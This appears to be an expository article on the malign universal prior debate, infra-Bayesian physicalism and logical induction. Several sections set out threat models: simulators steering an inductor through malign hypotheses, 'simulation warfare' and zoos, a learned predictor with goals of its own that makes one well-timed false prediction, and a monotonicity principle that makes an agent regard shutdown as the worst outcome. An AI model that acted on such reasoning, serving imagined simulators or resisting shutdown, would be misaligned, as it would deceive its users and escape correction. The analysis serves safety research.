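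Program lengths matter only when the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many of both real and simulated Oracles, and counting can't compare them. Solomonoff's prior is one way to weight them. Matolcsi finds it odd to weight moments within a universe by how easy they are to describe, and his version avoids this as long as the numbers of Oracles are finite. But it relies on guesses about how many simulations civilisations run and why, which are no easier to check than Xu's bit counts.

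Christiano also suggested, in the discussion under Xu's article, that an agent should choose actions by their expected utility and use induction only for that purpose. The malign hypotheses may dominate predictions of the agent's experience without dominating the calculation of what it values. This helps only if the agent already has the right utility function. If it learns its values by predicting a human teacher, the agents inside the malign hypotheses can control those values by controlling the predictions.

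Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesian physicalism partly in response to this problem, argues in another review of Xu's article that any sufficiently powerful Cartesian agent is vulnerable. In her story, wizards summon a highly intelligent being, the Holy One, to repair their cosmos. The being has no memories and wonders why it woke up as the Holy One and not as a milkmaid or a patch of sea. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate exactly its point of view, concludes that one of these civilisations is its true creator, and begins to serve that creator's wishes.

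According to Kosoy, three conditions are enough for this result: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to estimate which civilisations exist and what they would simulate. None of these requires unlimited computing power. She thinks any capable agent needs the preference for simplicity, and that it would be dangerous to rely on the agent being too weak to complete the reasoning, which leaves the second condition as the one to change. She thinks a physicalist agent, whose hypotheses describe the world without a bridge rule, would still consider malign hypotheses, but these would no longer be far shorter than the alternatives.

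One commenter found it hard to imagine trusting such reasoning with more than 95% confidence. Kosoy replied that if a theory of simulators explained the exact values of some physical constants, and no other theory did, it would be reasonable to believe in the simulators. This example supports her claim about the form of the reasoning, but it also shows how much depends on evidence that nobody has, since no such theory has yet made a confirmed prediction.

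### Taylor's proposals and their limits

Taylor examines a series of repairs, each addressing a weakness in the one before. The first is naturalised induction, in which the inductor's hypotheses account for its being a physical device with a particular prior. The honest hypothesis then also gets the anthropic update, so the agents lose that advantage.

A naturalised inductor is vulnerable to a different attack, which Taylor calls simulation warfare. Suppose aliens guess the sensor data that the human inductor will receive. They build 999 inductors of the same design and feed each one those data, followed by a message of their choice. An inductor that has seen the data then has good reason to assign 99.9% probability to the aliens' message coming next. This belief is accurate, because most inductors in this position do see the message, but it is disastrous for the one inductor that humans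 are using.

We might tell the inductor to ignore simulations. Taylor replies that the aliens could instead use real planets, which she calls zoos, and have nanobots alter what the person in the sealed room sends out. Such a planet is as physical as ours, so no test for simulations would exclude it.

Importance-weighting would weight each inductor by how much of the universe its decisions affect. Humanity might one day influence many galaxies, while the inhabitants of a zoo influence only what their keepers allow. But somebody has to define importance before the inductor has learned anything about the universe. If the definition counted volume, for example, the aliens could give each zoo control of a vast region of empty space that is worthless to them. Taylor is pessimistic about finding a definition without such a loophole.

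A comment under Taylor's post proposes a defence in two stages. The first shortens the honest hypothesis by letting hypotheses refer in few bits to the agent's own source code and perhaps to supplied models of physics. An honest hypothesis could then specify the agent's location as "the place where this code is running" instead of giving coordinates. In the invented count, cutting 130 bits would leave the honest hypothesis at 870 bits, 20 more than the malign one, and the odds against it would fall from 10^45 to 1 to about a million to one.

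In the second stage, the agent acts cautiously, relying on a prediction only if all the hypotheses above some small threshold of weight agree on it. A threshold of one in a billion (about 30 bits) would include the honest hypothesis, so the agent would wait or ask for help whenever a malign hypothesis disagreed with it. Without the first stage, the threshold would have to be below 2^(−150), and so many hypotheses would have to agree that the agent would hardly ever act. Christiano argues more generally that confidence thresholds require the honest hypothesis to be within a few tens of bits of the malign ones.

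Taylor compares the second stage to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a system may decline to answer but must not answer wrongly. She considers it a decent approach for agents that learn only short-term, instrumental goals and then help build better agents. But waiting is not always safe, and some questions will never get an answer that settles the disagreement.

Xu suggests making the universal machine unpredictable, for example by deriving it from very precise historical data. Agents who cannot predict which machine someone will use cannot concentrate on the users whose machines favour them. On Xu's figures, this would remove 20 to 30 bits of their advantage, but they would keep whatever they gain from a simpler output channel. The defence would also fail against a civilisation that could simulate the history in enough detail.

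### Computable priors

Practical predictors are computable, so the argument matters little unless some version applies to them. A commenter on Wyeth's post describes a simple computable case in which all strings of N bits get equal weight and each is run as a program for at most T steps. A predictor whose code takes L bits can be followed by any of 2^(N−L) endings, so its share of the total is 2^(−L), just as under the universal prior. The loss bound also holds for every predictor that fits within the limits on length and running time. If both the honest and the malign hypothesis fit, the bit count is unchanged.

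However, the time limit T excludes most simulated universes. It also excludes a faithful simulation of ours, so the best remaining hypotheses will be models that take shortcuts. Another commenter warned that a search through so many programs might find an efficient predictor with goals of its own, which could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction that served them. The first commenter cited the loss bound in reply, but this doesn't answer the warning, because one well-timed error may be enough to serve the predictor's goals.

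The speed prior penalizes running time, which allows a more detailed comparison. The numbers are again invented, and the penalty in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps.

| Hypothesis | Length | Running time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malign: simulate a universe in full | 850 bits | 2^400 steps | 1,250 bits |
| Honest: model the room and the sensor | 1,100 bits | 2^60 steps | 1,160 bits |
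| Malign: reason about what simulators would do | 950 bits | 2^70 steps | 1,020 bits |

The penalty on running time puts the full simulation 90 bits behind the honest model, as the penalty's supporters hoped. But with these numbers the third hypothesis beats the honest model by 140 bits, because it predicts the simulators' output by reasoning about them in general terms instead of running a universe. Taylor doubts that the speed prior would be enough, since abstract reasoning can be both short and fast. Kosoy likewise stresses that an inductor can infer what an attacker would do without simulating the attacker.

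Xu reports a further worry from the researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network and then run it. Requiring the network to be fast too could add more time to the search than it saves, so even a program selected strongly for speed might contain a slower part with room for malign reasoning. Taylor mentions that Christiano considers neural networks without weight sharing to be probably benign predictors. In such a network each step of computation needs its own parameters, so a short description cannot produce a long calculation. Most useful networks share weights, and Taylor notes that a large enough convolutional network, which applies the same parameters all over an image, can simulate the Game of Life.

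The agents also face a tighter limit, because calculating the cut-off prior by running every program takes up to 2^N × T steps and each hypothesis has only T. No hypothesis can calculate the prior it belongs to this way, so malign agents would again depend on shortcuts. They would also have to know which computable prior they were attacking. Computable approximations need not converge, as Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, so an attack designed for one may fail against another.

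A computable predictor can thus have an excellent loss bound and still fail on a single crucial prediction, so the argument still describes a possible problem for computable priors. Its strongest claim, that malign hypotheses would have most of the weight, no longer follows. That claim relied on a prior that ignores running time, under which a program can simulate a whole universe without losing weight. Whether a given computable predictor is vulnerable depends on which reasoning processes fit within its limits.

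Most participants in the debate expect little practical effect. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and Matolcsi thinks there are more ordinary reasons to distrust an Oracle. Charlie Steiner calls the prior malign but "not a big deal" in the title of a 2022 post, which is listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong. Christiano considers the problem unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argues that if a predictor finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself, its designers have used their computing power badly and would want to fix that even if the hypothesis were harmless. Kosoy disagrees, because a predictor that only reasons about what distant simulators would do need not waste any computing power.

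## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the missing physicalist AIXI

Kosoy's remedy for malign hypotheses changes what a hypothesis describes. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in November 2021, a hypothesis describes the whole physical world, without giving any observer a special place in it, instead of predicting the agent's own observations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations that world is running. An agent that knows its own source code can look for itself among them, so it needs no separate bridge rule.

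### Beliefs as sets of distributions

A Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over what may happen, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and judges each plan by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. (Loss is reward with the sign reversed.) The agent has no probabilities for which distribution is the right one, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

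In the podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy told Filan that the purpose is to cope with worlds that match none of the agent's hypotheses. In such a world, a Bayesian agent can go wrong even about the parts that one of its hypotheses describes correctly. Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence are 1 with probability 0.7, and the odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips. One hypothesis gives the right probability for the even bits but says each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.1. Another treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Each pair of bits shifts the odds towards the coin-flip hypothesis by a factor of about 1.5 on average, so the agent becomes certain of a hypothesis that is wrong about the even bits.

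An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the 0.7 probability for the even bits and leave the odd bits open. The hypothesis is then the set of all distributions that give the even bits this probability. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss is no higher than the worst case it calculated.

Averaging the set into one distribution would remove this guarantee. Suppose the agent can either bet that the next odd bit is 1, losing 1 if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, or decline and lose 0.6. An agent that averages treats the bit as a fair coin, expects to lose 0.5, and bets. The infra-Bayesian agent declines because the bet has an expected loss of 1 under the worst distribution in the set.

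Physicalism uses a slightly more general kind of set, in which each member's probabilities may add up to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel call such a member a contribution. The set must be closed and convex, and if it contains a contribution, it must also contain every contribution that is nowhere higher than that one. Contributions look like semimeasures, but their missing probability has a different source, because the agent may have deleted some possibilities without scaling up the rest. The definition does not involve computability.

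### Physicalist hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel start with a finite list of programs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. For example, two programs with one-bit outputs give four computational universes. An agent with limited computing power does not know which universe is mathematically correct. Each universe also assigns outputs to programs that never halt, which causes no problems because no observation could contradict those outputs.

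A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set Φ of possible physical states, or whole histories, and a joint belief Θ about Γ and Φ. Θ is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. Φ can differ between hypotheses, so one can describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields.

Suppose a calculator is about to display 7 × 9, and the agent has not worked out the answer. Its belief might allow pairs in which the program's output and the number on the screen are both 63 or both 62, but no pair in which they differ. The screen then depends on the program's output, which is what it means for the calculator to run the program. If the screen is broken and shows 0 whatever the answer, and nothing else in the calculator depends on the answer, the belief gives no reason to think the program is running.

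### The bridge transform

The bridge transform makes this idea precise. It adds a third item to each pair, a set α of computational universes that the physical facts do not distinguish. A program is running if every universe in α gives it the same output. If the outputs differ, nothing physical depends on the difference, so the program is at most partly running.

The transform Br(Θ) is the set of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

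1. θ is positive only where y ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id) θ ∈ Θ.

In the second condition, s rewrites the outputs of programs arbitrarily and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes every triple whose rewritten universe is outside α, and pr drops α from the remaining triples. The result must be a contribution that the original belief allowed. So if the physical facts really leave some outputs open, we can change those outputs without producing anything that the hypothesis rules out.

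The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and two physical outcomes, A and B. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output but knows the probabilities of A and B given each output.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Let u_A be the probability that the outcome is A and the program is not running, which means α = {0, 1}, and define u_B in the same way. If we rewrite every output as 0, the result has to fit the first row, so u_A is at most 0.9 and u_B at most 0.1. If we rewrite every output as 1, it has to fit the second row, so u_A is at most 0.2 and u_B at most 0.8. Together these limits give

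u_A + u_B ≤ 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

The upper probability that the program is not run is therefore 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that in this one-program case, this upper probability always equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two rows. Here that distance is ½(|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7.

We can picture the world as working in two ways. With probability 0.3, it draws the outcome from the part that the two rows have in common, without running the program. With probability 0.7, it runs the program and produces A for output 0 and B for output 1. This reproduces both rows. The upper probability would be 1 if the rows were identical and 0 if they had no outcome in common.

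The transform gives only an upper bound on this probability. The probability that the program is running could still be 1, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal something else that depends on the program.

The construction also shows why physicalism needs sets of distributions. Suppose the agent were certain that the output is 0. Its belief would then contain nothing with output 1, so rewriting 0 as 1 would violate the second condition wherever α = {0, 1}. The program would count as running everywhere, even in an empty universe. Under any single probability distribution, nearly all programs would similarly count as running all the time.

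Mixing hypotheses requires some care as well. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lamp shows the program's output, and that under another it shows the opposite. The program is running in both cases. But if we average the two with equal weights before applying the transform, the lamp becomes a fair coin flip whatever the output is, and the program no longer seems to be needed. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately and average afterwards, with ζ(i) as the prior probability of hypothesis i:

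Br(ζ) = Σ ζ(i) Br(Θᵢ), with the physical states dropped

### How the agent finds itself and chooses

The agent's own program, G, takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Without using coordinates to locate itself, the agent can check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the case where G responds to a red room by raising the left hand with the case where G responds by raising the right. If the physical world differs between these cases, G must be running with a red room as its input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

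The number of copies makes no difference, so eighty computers that run G on the same input count the same as one. Kosoy defended this to Filan with the example of a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. It is unclear whether that computer contains one copy of the AI or two.

To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that G's outputs agree with that policy and calculates the worst expected loss. It supposes this only for histories it could have reached, meaning those where G also runs on every earlier part of the history and would have taken the recorded actions. Without this restriction, the agent would have to take responsibility for copies started with false memories, so it could never rely on its memory and could not learn. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative because they have not yet proved that agents that use it learn well.

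Losses depend only on which computations are running and what they output. A physicalist agent that wants paperclips therefore wants the world to run computations that describe a universe with many paperclips, and it values simulated paperclips as much as real ones. All physicalist agents thus have loss functions of the same form. Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that this makes it trivial to define when two agents have the same goals, whereas two Cartesian agents with different sensors have rewards defined over different things.

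For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel use this loss:

L(y, α) = min over experienced histories h of [ max over complete continuations d of h of L(d) ]

The minimum selects the best-off copy. Because of the maximum, a copy that stops running before the end counts as if the worst possible future had followed.

With this loss, they prove that physicalism agrees with the Cartesian framework when there really is a boundary between agent and environment. Converting a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one leaves the expected loss of every policy unchanged. The proof assumes that the agent's computer does not run G on histories other than the one the agent experiences, because a physicalist would count those simulations as experiences too. The result holds for individual hypotheses of this kind, but difficulties arise with the priors that weight them.

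### The case against AIXI

Kosoy and Appel discuss AIXI mainly to criticize it. They accept that a thousand-bit bridge rule adds only about a thousand bits to a predictor's loss, but reply that extra bits can hurt an agent far more than a predictor. Suppose an agent has to find an n-bit password by trial and error. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 20-bit password may take about a million attempts. This is a good reason not to judge an agent by its log loss, but a physicalist agent would have to guess the password too. The example shows that unnecessary complexity can greatly slow an agent down, but it doesn't show how often a bridge rule has that effect.

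Their other examples concern the form of the hypotheses. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, every pixel goes black. Among hypotheses about pixels, "ordinary physics until all the pixels are black, then a different fine-structure constant" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. A hypothesis about the physical world would have to specify a camera, a complicated object, to make the same exception. If the exception adds 20 bits, AIXI still gives odds of about a million to one against it. This is enough for most purposes, but a large enough reward or threat attached to the exception could determine what AIXI does.

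A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted. It could learn about evolution from the fossils it observes, but it could not treat the fact that evolution explains its own existence as evidence for the theory. For a physicalist agent, a hypothesis may imply that G is never run. The agent's choices make little difference under such a hypothesis, so its decisions depend mostly on the hypotheses that predict its existence.

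### Physicalist intelligence

Algorithmic information theory also has a constructive role, in a measure of how well an agent performs. Choose a prior ζ over hypotheses and a distribution ξ over policies. Kosoy and Appel define the physicalist intelligence of G as

g(G) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ} [ L(G, π, ζ) ≤ L(G, G\*, ζ) ]

Here G\* is the policy that G actually carries out, and L(G, π, ζ) is the expected loss if the agent with source code G followed policy π. The formula uses the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent. If that probability is 1/1,024 and the logarithm is to base 2, the agent's intelligence is 10 bits.

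Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ. A simplicity prior over policies gives π a probability of at least c · 2^(−K(π)), for some constant c. This puts a ceiling on intelligence:

1. The agent's own policy does at least as well as itself, so it is always among the policies that count.
2. The probability in the formula is therefore at least ξ(G\*), which is at least c · 2^(−K(G\*)).
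3. Taking minus the logarithm gives g(G) ≤ K(G\*) + log(1/c).
4. The source code determines the policy, so K(G\*) is at most K(G) plus a constant.

An agent with a 1,000-bit program thus has an intelligence of at most about 1,000 bits.

The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on g through ξ, the simplicity prior over policies. If two such priors assign every event probabilities within a factor of 2^b of each other, the two values of g differ by at most b bits. In this respect g is better than Legg–Hutter intelligence, where a change of machine can take AIXI from nearly the highest score to nearly the lowest. But changing ζ, the prior over hypotheses, can change which policies do well, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does, and no additive constant limits this effect.

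The ceiling is also oddly low for some agents that work by brute force. A program that tries every policy and picks the best may be very short. If its prior and loss function are also short and computable, its policy has a short description, so its intelligence is low by this measure however difficult the search was. One way to avoid this is to include running time in ξ, as the speed prior does. If a policy's probability is at least 2^(−length) divided by the number of steps, a 1,000-bit program that takes 2^60 steps has a ceiling of 1,060 bits, and a slower program of the same length has a higher one.

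### Why nobody has defined a physicalist AIXI

No other agent beats AIXI on average. The obvious physicalist counterpart would have infinite g, so a policy drawn at random from a simplicity prior would have zero probability of matching it. The ceiling rules this out for any agent with a finite program, because the prior gives that agent's own policy a positive probability.

The ceiling would not apply to an uncomputable agent, but g is not defined for one, because the bridge transform identifies the agent by its source code and an uncomputable agent has none. AIXI's formula can define an uncomputable policy because it contains no reference to AIXI. In the physicalist formula, however, G appears in the loss, in the test of which histories are real, and in the policy under evaluation.

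Kosoy and Appel consider allowing non-uniform agents, which do not need one finite program that covers every case. The definition then becomes circular. An optimal agent would have to satisfy

L(G, G\*, ζ) = min over π of L(G, π, ζ)

We could fix some code G, find the best policy for an agent with that code, and write new code that carries out the policy. But the agent's code would then no longer be G, and a different policy may be best for an agent with the new code. The procedure would have to reach code that carries out the best policy for an agent with that same code, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to guarantee that such code exists.

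The circularity can be resolved if the agent accepts a small margin ε. G could obtain its own code by quining, a technique that can give any program access to its own text, then search through the policies and carry out one whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents of this kind could have any finite intelligence once the theory is extended to unlimited time horizons, though they list the proof as future work. Such an agent would not be unique, because different programs can refer to their own code in different ways and then behave differently. Physicalism therefore has no counterpart to the single formula that defines AIXI for a given universal machine.

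### Why dominance does not carry over

We can redescribe a selfish physicalist agent as a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior over its observations. The universal prior dominates every computable prior, so it might seem that AIXI must do almost as well as the physicalist agent once it has enough data.

Kosoy and Appel reply that this prior has to contain the agent's source code, because a physicalist agent predicts its observations by working out where that code is running. If some hypotheses allow several copies of the agent, the prior also has to contain the loss function. To apply physicalism to itself, AIXI would need the universal prior to include a hypothesis that contains AIXI's code. No such hypothesis exists, because no finite program computes AIXI.

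A computable Cartesian agent has finite code, but the ceiling on intelligence means that a highly intelligent agent's code must be long. If the agent has an intelligence of a million bits, its code is at least about a million bits long, and a hypothesis that contains the code has a weight of roughly 2^(−1,000,000) or less. Dominance still holds, but allows up to a million bits of loss before the agent reasons as a physicalist. This guarantee gets worse as the agent gets more intelligent. A million bits is not much for a predictor with a camera, but an agent may do something irreversible before then, and a malign hypothesis with a shorter description has the advantage during that time.

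Conversely, expressing a Cartesian hypothesis in physicalist terms also requires mentioning the agent's code, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to dualism. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of every hypothesis relative to the agent's code, so that mentioning the code would add no length to either kind of hypothesis. This might put physicalism and dualism on nearly equal terms for selfish agents. The resulting prior would refer to the agent that uses it, and Kosoy and Appel expect quining to deal with this circularity.

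Kosoy later qualified the conclusion in her interview with Filan. A Cartesian agent that can run experiments on a computer might have a short way to refer to its own code, as a program that the computer can run. In her toy example, AIXI has access to a computer with a halting oracle. That computer can run AIXI from a short program, so "the world is running this program" becomes a short hypothesis. Some Cartesian agents might thus discover physicalism on their own. Kosoy still sees advantages in starting with physicalism, and thinks theorists would need it anyway to understand what such an agent ends up believing.

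### The prior that remains to be built

All these comparisons depend on a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses. The 2021 work does not define one, and lists "a natural candidate for the Solomonoff prior" among its open problems. The usual construction cannot be used unchanged, because each program in it produces a single semimeasure, whereas a physicalist hypothesis is a set of contributions that links programs to physics.

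Kosoy told Filan that the construction should not be hard. One could replace Solomonoff's ordinary machines with oracle machines, whose oracle may return any answer. The possible answers would supply the Knightian uncertainty, and program length would determine each machine's weight.

She has since sketched a version designed for physicalism. A machine can look up the outputs of programs in two computational universes, y and y′. It also receives random bits and "ambiguous" bits, whose probabilities are unspecified. It must decide whether y′ belongs to α when y is the correct universe. It may answer no only if it has looked up a program to which y and y′ assign different outputs. This rule prevents a short machine from treating two universes as physically different without identifying a computation on which the difference depends.

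The sketch describes how to build hypotheses, but no theorem yet shows that it does for physicalism what Solomonoff's construction does for prediction. If losses are never negative, a policy's loss under hypothesis i would be at most its loss under the whole mixture divided by ζ(i). But AIXI's prior satisfies a similar inequality, and dogmatic priors can still make AIXI do nothing. The weights would also still depend on the choice of universal machine.

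### What physicalism does to malign hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel claim that physicalism would remove the advantage malign hypotheses get from the honest hypothesis's complicated bridge rule. A physicalist agent knows that it is G, so the honest hypothesis does not have to specify which object in the universe the agent is. They do not claim that this would make attacks by simulators impossible.

The invented bit counts from the previous section show how much this could matter. There, the honest hypothesis took 1,000 bits and the malign one 850. Without the bits for reading an output, they become:

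| What the hypothesis must specify | Honest | Malign |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and initial state | 400 bits | 300 bits |
| That agents evolve and decide to attack | – | 80 bits |
| Which target they simulate | – | 0 to 300 bits |
| Total | 400 bits | 380 to 680 bits |

The last entry is now a range because a physicalist hypothesis has no single output channel. Simulators who run many targets at once don't have to single one out. But if they run G on too many different inputs, G's choices hardly affect the loss, and Kosoy and Appel expect such hypotheses to have little influence.

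In the worst case, the malign hypothesis now leads by 20 bits instead of 150. That gap is small enough that the cautious agent described earlier, which acts only when all the leading hypotheses agree, would take the honest hypothesis into account. Kosoy and Appel mean this kind of defence when they mention "consensus"-type algorithms.

However, the table includes no bits for connecting the physical world with the outputs of programs. Filan asked Kosoy whether this connection is given. She answered that the prior should allow every possible connection, and that the agent would use its evidence to narrow them down. This explains how the agent could learn the right connection, but not how many bits it takes to describe it. If an honest hypothesis needs 600 bits to specify which voltages depend on G, those bits are in effect a bridge rule.

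A better answer might be that the connection follows from mathematics. If a simulation of the laws of physics contains a computer that runs G, the outputs of the simulation and of G cannot vary independently. The agent could work this out by calculation, so the hypothesis would not need to include it. But before running the programs, the agent would need well-organised beliefs about how their outputs are related. Until someone specifies the prior, we cannot tell which answer is right, so the claim about malign hypotheses remains a plausible expectation.

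Physicalism weakens one attack on naturalised induction. In Taylor's simulation warfare, aliens build 999 copies of an inductor so that it expects to be one of theirs. Physicalist agents do not count copies, so 999 simulations with the same history have no more weight than one.

But the selfish loss function gives simulators another way to influence the agent. Suppose a hypothesis contains both the real agent and a simulation with the same history, and the simulators will give their copy a perfect life if G opens a certain door. The two copies run the same program on the same input, so they act alike. Only the best-off copy affects the loss, so one such simulation would be enough to make the agent open the door, whatever then happens to it in the real world.

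Kosoy also hopes for a more general protection. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem shows that two Bayesians with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Kosoy regards a malign prior as a failure of such agreement, in which an AI concludes that it is in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, does not. This happens because each Cartesian agent has a prior about its own observations. She conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree, because none of them privileges its own point of view. A proof would be a stronger defence than any bit count, since it would not depend on the lengths of particular hypotheses.

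### The monotonicity problem

The strangest feature of the 2021 theory is that an agent's preference for a computation not to run has no effect on its actions, because the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. Suppose an agent wants to prevent a computation that amounts to a person suffering, and assigns a loss of 1 if it runs and 0 if it does not. Whatever the agent does, its belief allows for the computation to be running somewhere. The agent judges every action by the worst case, so every action has a loss of 1.

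The only preferences that can affect behaviour are those for more computation. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. If an agent could have only two experiences, a red room and a green room, its loss would have to satisfy

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both)

A selfish agent must therefore regard its own death as the worst possible outcome, which makes it harder to build one that accepts being shut down. It can also never think that another copy of itself makes things worse. An unselfish agent must prefer any world, however terrible, to the destruction of everything it cares about. Most people do not have such preferences, and Kosoy and Appel find this requirement odd.

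This design is meant to let an agent replace a rough description of the world with a more detailed one without contradicting its earlier beliefs. For example, a description in terms of quantum fields might summarize something finer that scientists have not discovered, and the finer details might depend on further computations. If the rough description had ruled out a computation, the more detailed one could contradict it.

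They think the clash with human preferences most plausibly arises because people are not perfect physicalists. They also suggest that apparent preferences against existence might come from doubts about whether death is the end, since nobody has experienced it before. Alternatively, we might accept the consequences. They argue that the practical damage could be small even if an AI learned a person's values and then applied the principle. The AI would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but those would be the only options only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds and judge the result only by the best of them. They say that there is usually no incentive to do this, but an AI that had to satisfy several people could give each of them a world, and one person's world might contain atrocities against another.

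Ogren presents a version without the principle, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. This version starts from hypotheses about pairs (y, α) only, without a set of physical states. These hypotheses must still pass the rewriting test, so they cannot contain confidence in a program's output unless that program is running. But they may imply that some programs are not running.

To obtain these hypotheses from physics, Ogren replaces the original transform with a conservative bridge transform. It keeps only the original's contributions in which α is as large as possible, plus whatever the rewriting test and the rules for sets of contributions require. Roughly, a program counts as not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be. Ogren proves that every permitted hypothesis can arise this way, including those in which particular programs do not run. An agent can then prefer that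 a computation not take place, and a selfish agent with several copies does not have to judge its situation by the luckiest copy.

The change has a drawback, which Ogren shows with a small example. In it, one program has two possible outputs and the world has only one physical state. Under the conservative transform, an agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is not running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. Learning more has introduced a possibility that the agent had excluded. This never happens under the original transform, because it allows both possibilities from the start.

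Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 but set it aside because they expected the loss of this property to interfere with learning. Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that one is not, which limits the guarantees any version of the theory can offer.

Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Physicalism has no regret bounds, which are limits on how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. In one sketch by Kosoy, the agent keeps a fixed prior about physics, because real-world experiments may lead it into traps, and learns about mathematics by running programs on a computer whose side effects it ignores. The regret bound would depend on the description length of the true hypothesis and the amount of computation needed to test it, but she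 has not yet worked out the formula.

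## Logical induction as a computable counterpart

Infra-Bayesian physicalism lets an agent be uncertain about what programs output, but it does not yet explain how the agent should revise those beliefs as it calculates. Logical induction is a theory of how to do this. Solomonoff induction does not need such a theory because it assumes unlimited computing power. The definition of M(x) sums the weights of the programs whose output begins with x, so a Solomonoff reasoner already knows what every program prints and is uncertain only about which one produced its data.

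Real reasoners often have the opposite problem. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. We know the program but not its output, which we could find by thinking, without observing anything new. Until we do, giving a 50% probability to the digit being odd seems sensible, but it violates the laws of probability. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and the axioms of arithmetic imply the correct answer. Anyone certain of the axioms must therefore already give a probability of 1 to the digit being odd if it is odd, and 0 if it is even.

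### The universal prior applied to mathematics

One remedy is to treat mathematics as data. The sentences of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can be numbered and encoded as a sequence in which bit N is 1 if sentence N is provable and 0 if its negation is. A proof search supplies some of the bits, and the universal prior, conditioned on them, gives probabilities for the others. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, the forum user cousin_it (2018) took this idea from an older paper by Abram Demski and predicted that the prior would pick up patterns among theorems long before the search could prove them.

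Kosoy replied that nobody had proved this. The theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane covers single bits that the earlier bits determine. If two future bits are certain to be equal, no known theorem guarantees that the prior gives both the same probability before either arrives.

cousin_it withdrew the claim and supplied a small counterexample for mixtures in general. Give half the weight to "even-numbered bits are 0, odd-numbered bits are random" and half to "odd-numbered bits are 0, even-numbered bits are random". Then feed in nothing but zeros. The first bit halves the weight of the hypothesis that calls it random, the second bit does the same to the other hypothesis, and the odds are equal again. The probability that all even-numbered bits are 0 moves between 1/2 and 1/3 forever, although every observation agrees with it. cousin_it would be surprised if the universal prior behaved like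 this, but could not prove that it doesn't.

Wei Dai raised a different objection, that the prior would end up favouring programs whose only mathematical content is a brute-force proof search. A short program could search all proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, print 1 for each sentence it proves and 0 for each it refutes, and flip a coin for the rest. It would fit every bit that a realistic proof search could supply, and few programs of similar length would do as well. cousin_it suggested using the speed prior instead. Charlie Steiner pointed out that rewarding speed alone favours a lookup table of known results, so the prior would have to balance running time against length.

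Demski's 2012 prior draws logical sentences at random, instead of bits, and keeps those that are consistent with the ones already chosen. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version that draws Turing machines that print lists of sentences, so that some infinite lists of axioms get positive probability. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* turns that version into a procedure that keeps outputting revised probabilities.

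Demski's 2012 algorithm already gives consistent probabilities in the limit. But a much cruder method can also be right about every theorem in the limit, by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing this to 1 when a proof is found. It is harder to assign good probabilities before the proofs are found.

### Markets, traders and exploitation

Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors start from the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. According to a classical argument, a rational person's probabilities never make such a set of bets look fair. This requirement is too strict for anyone with limited computing power, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the person doesn't can construct a Dutch book. *Logical Induction* weakens the requirement to cover only bookmakers who also have limited computing power.

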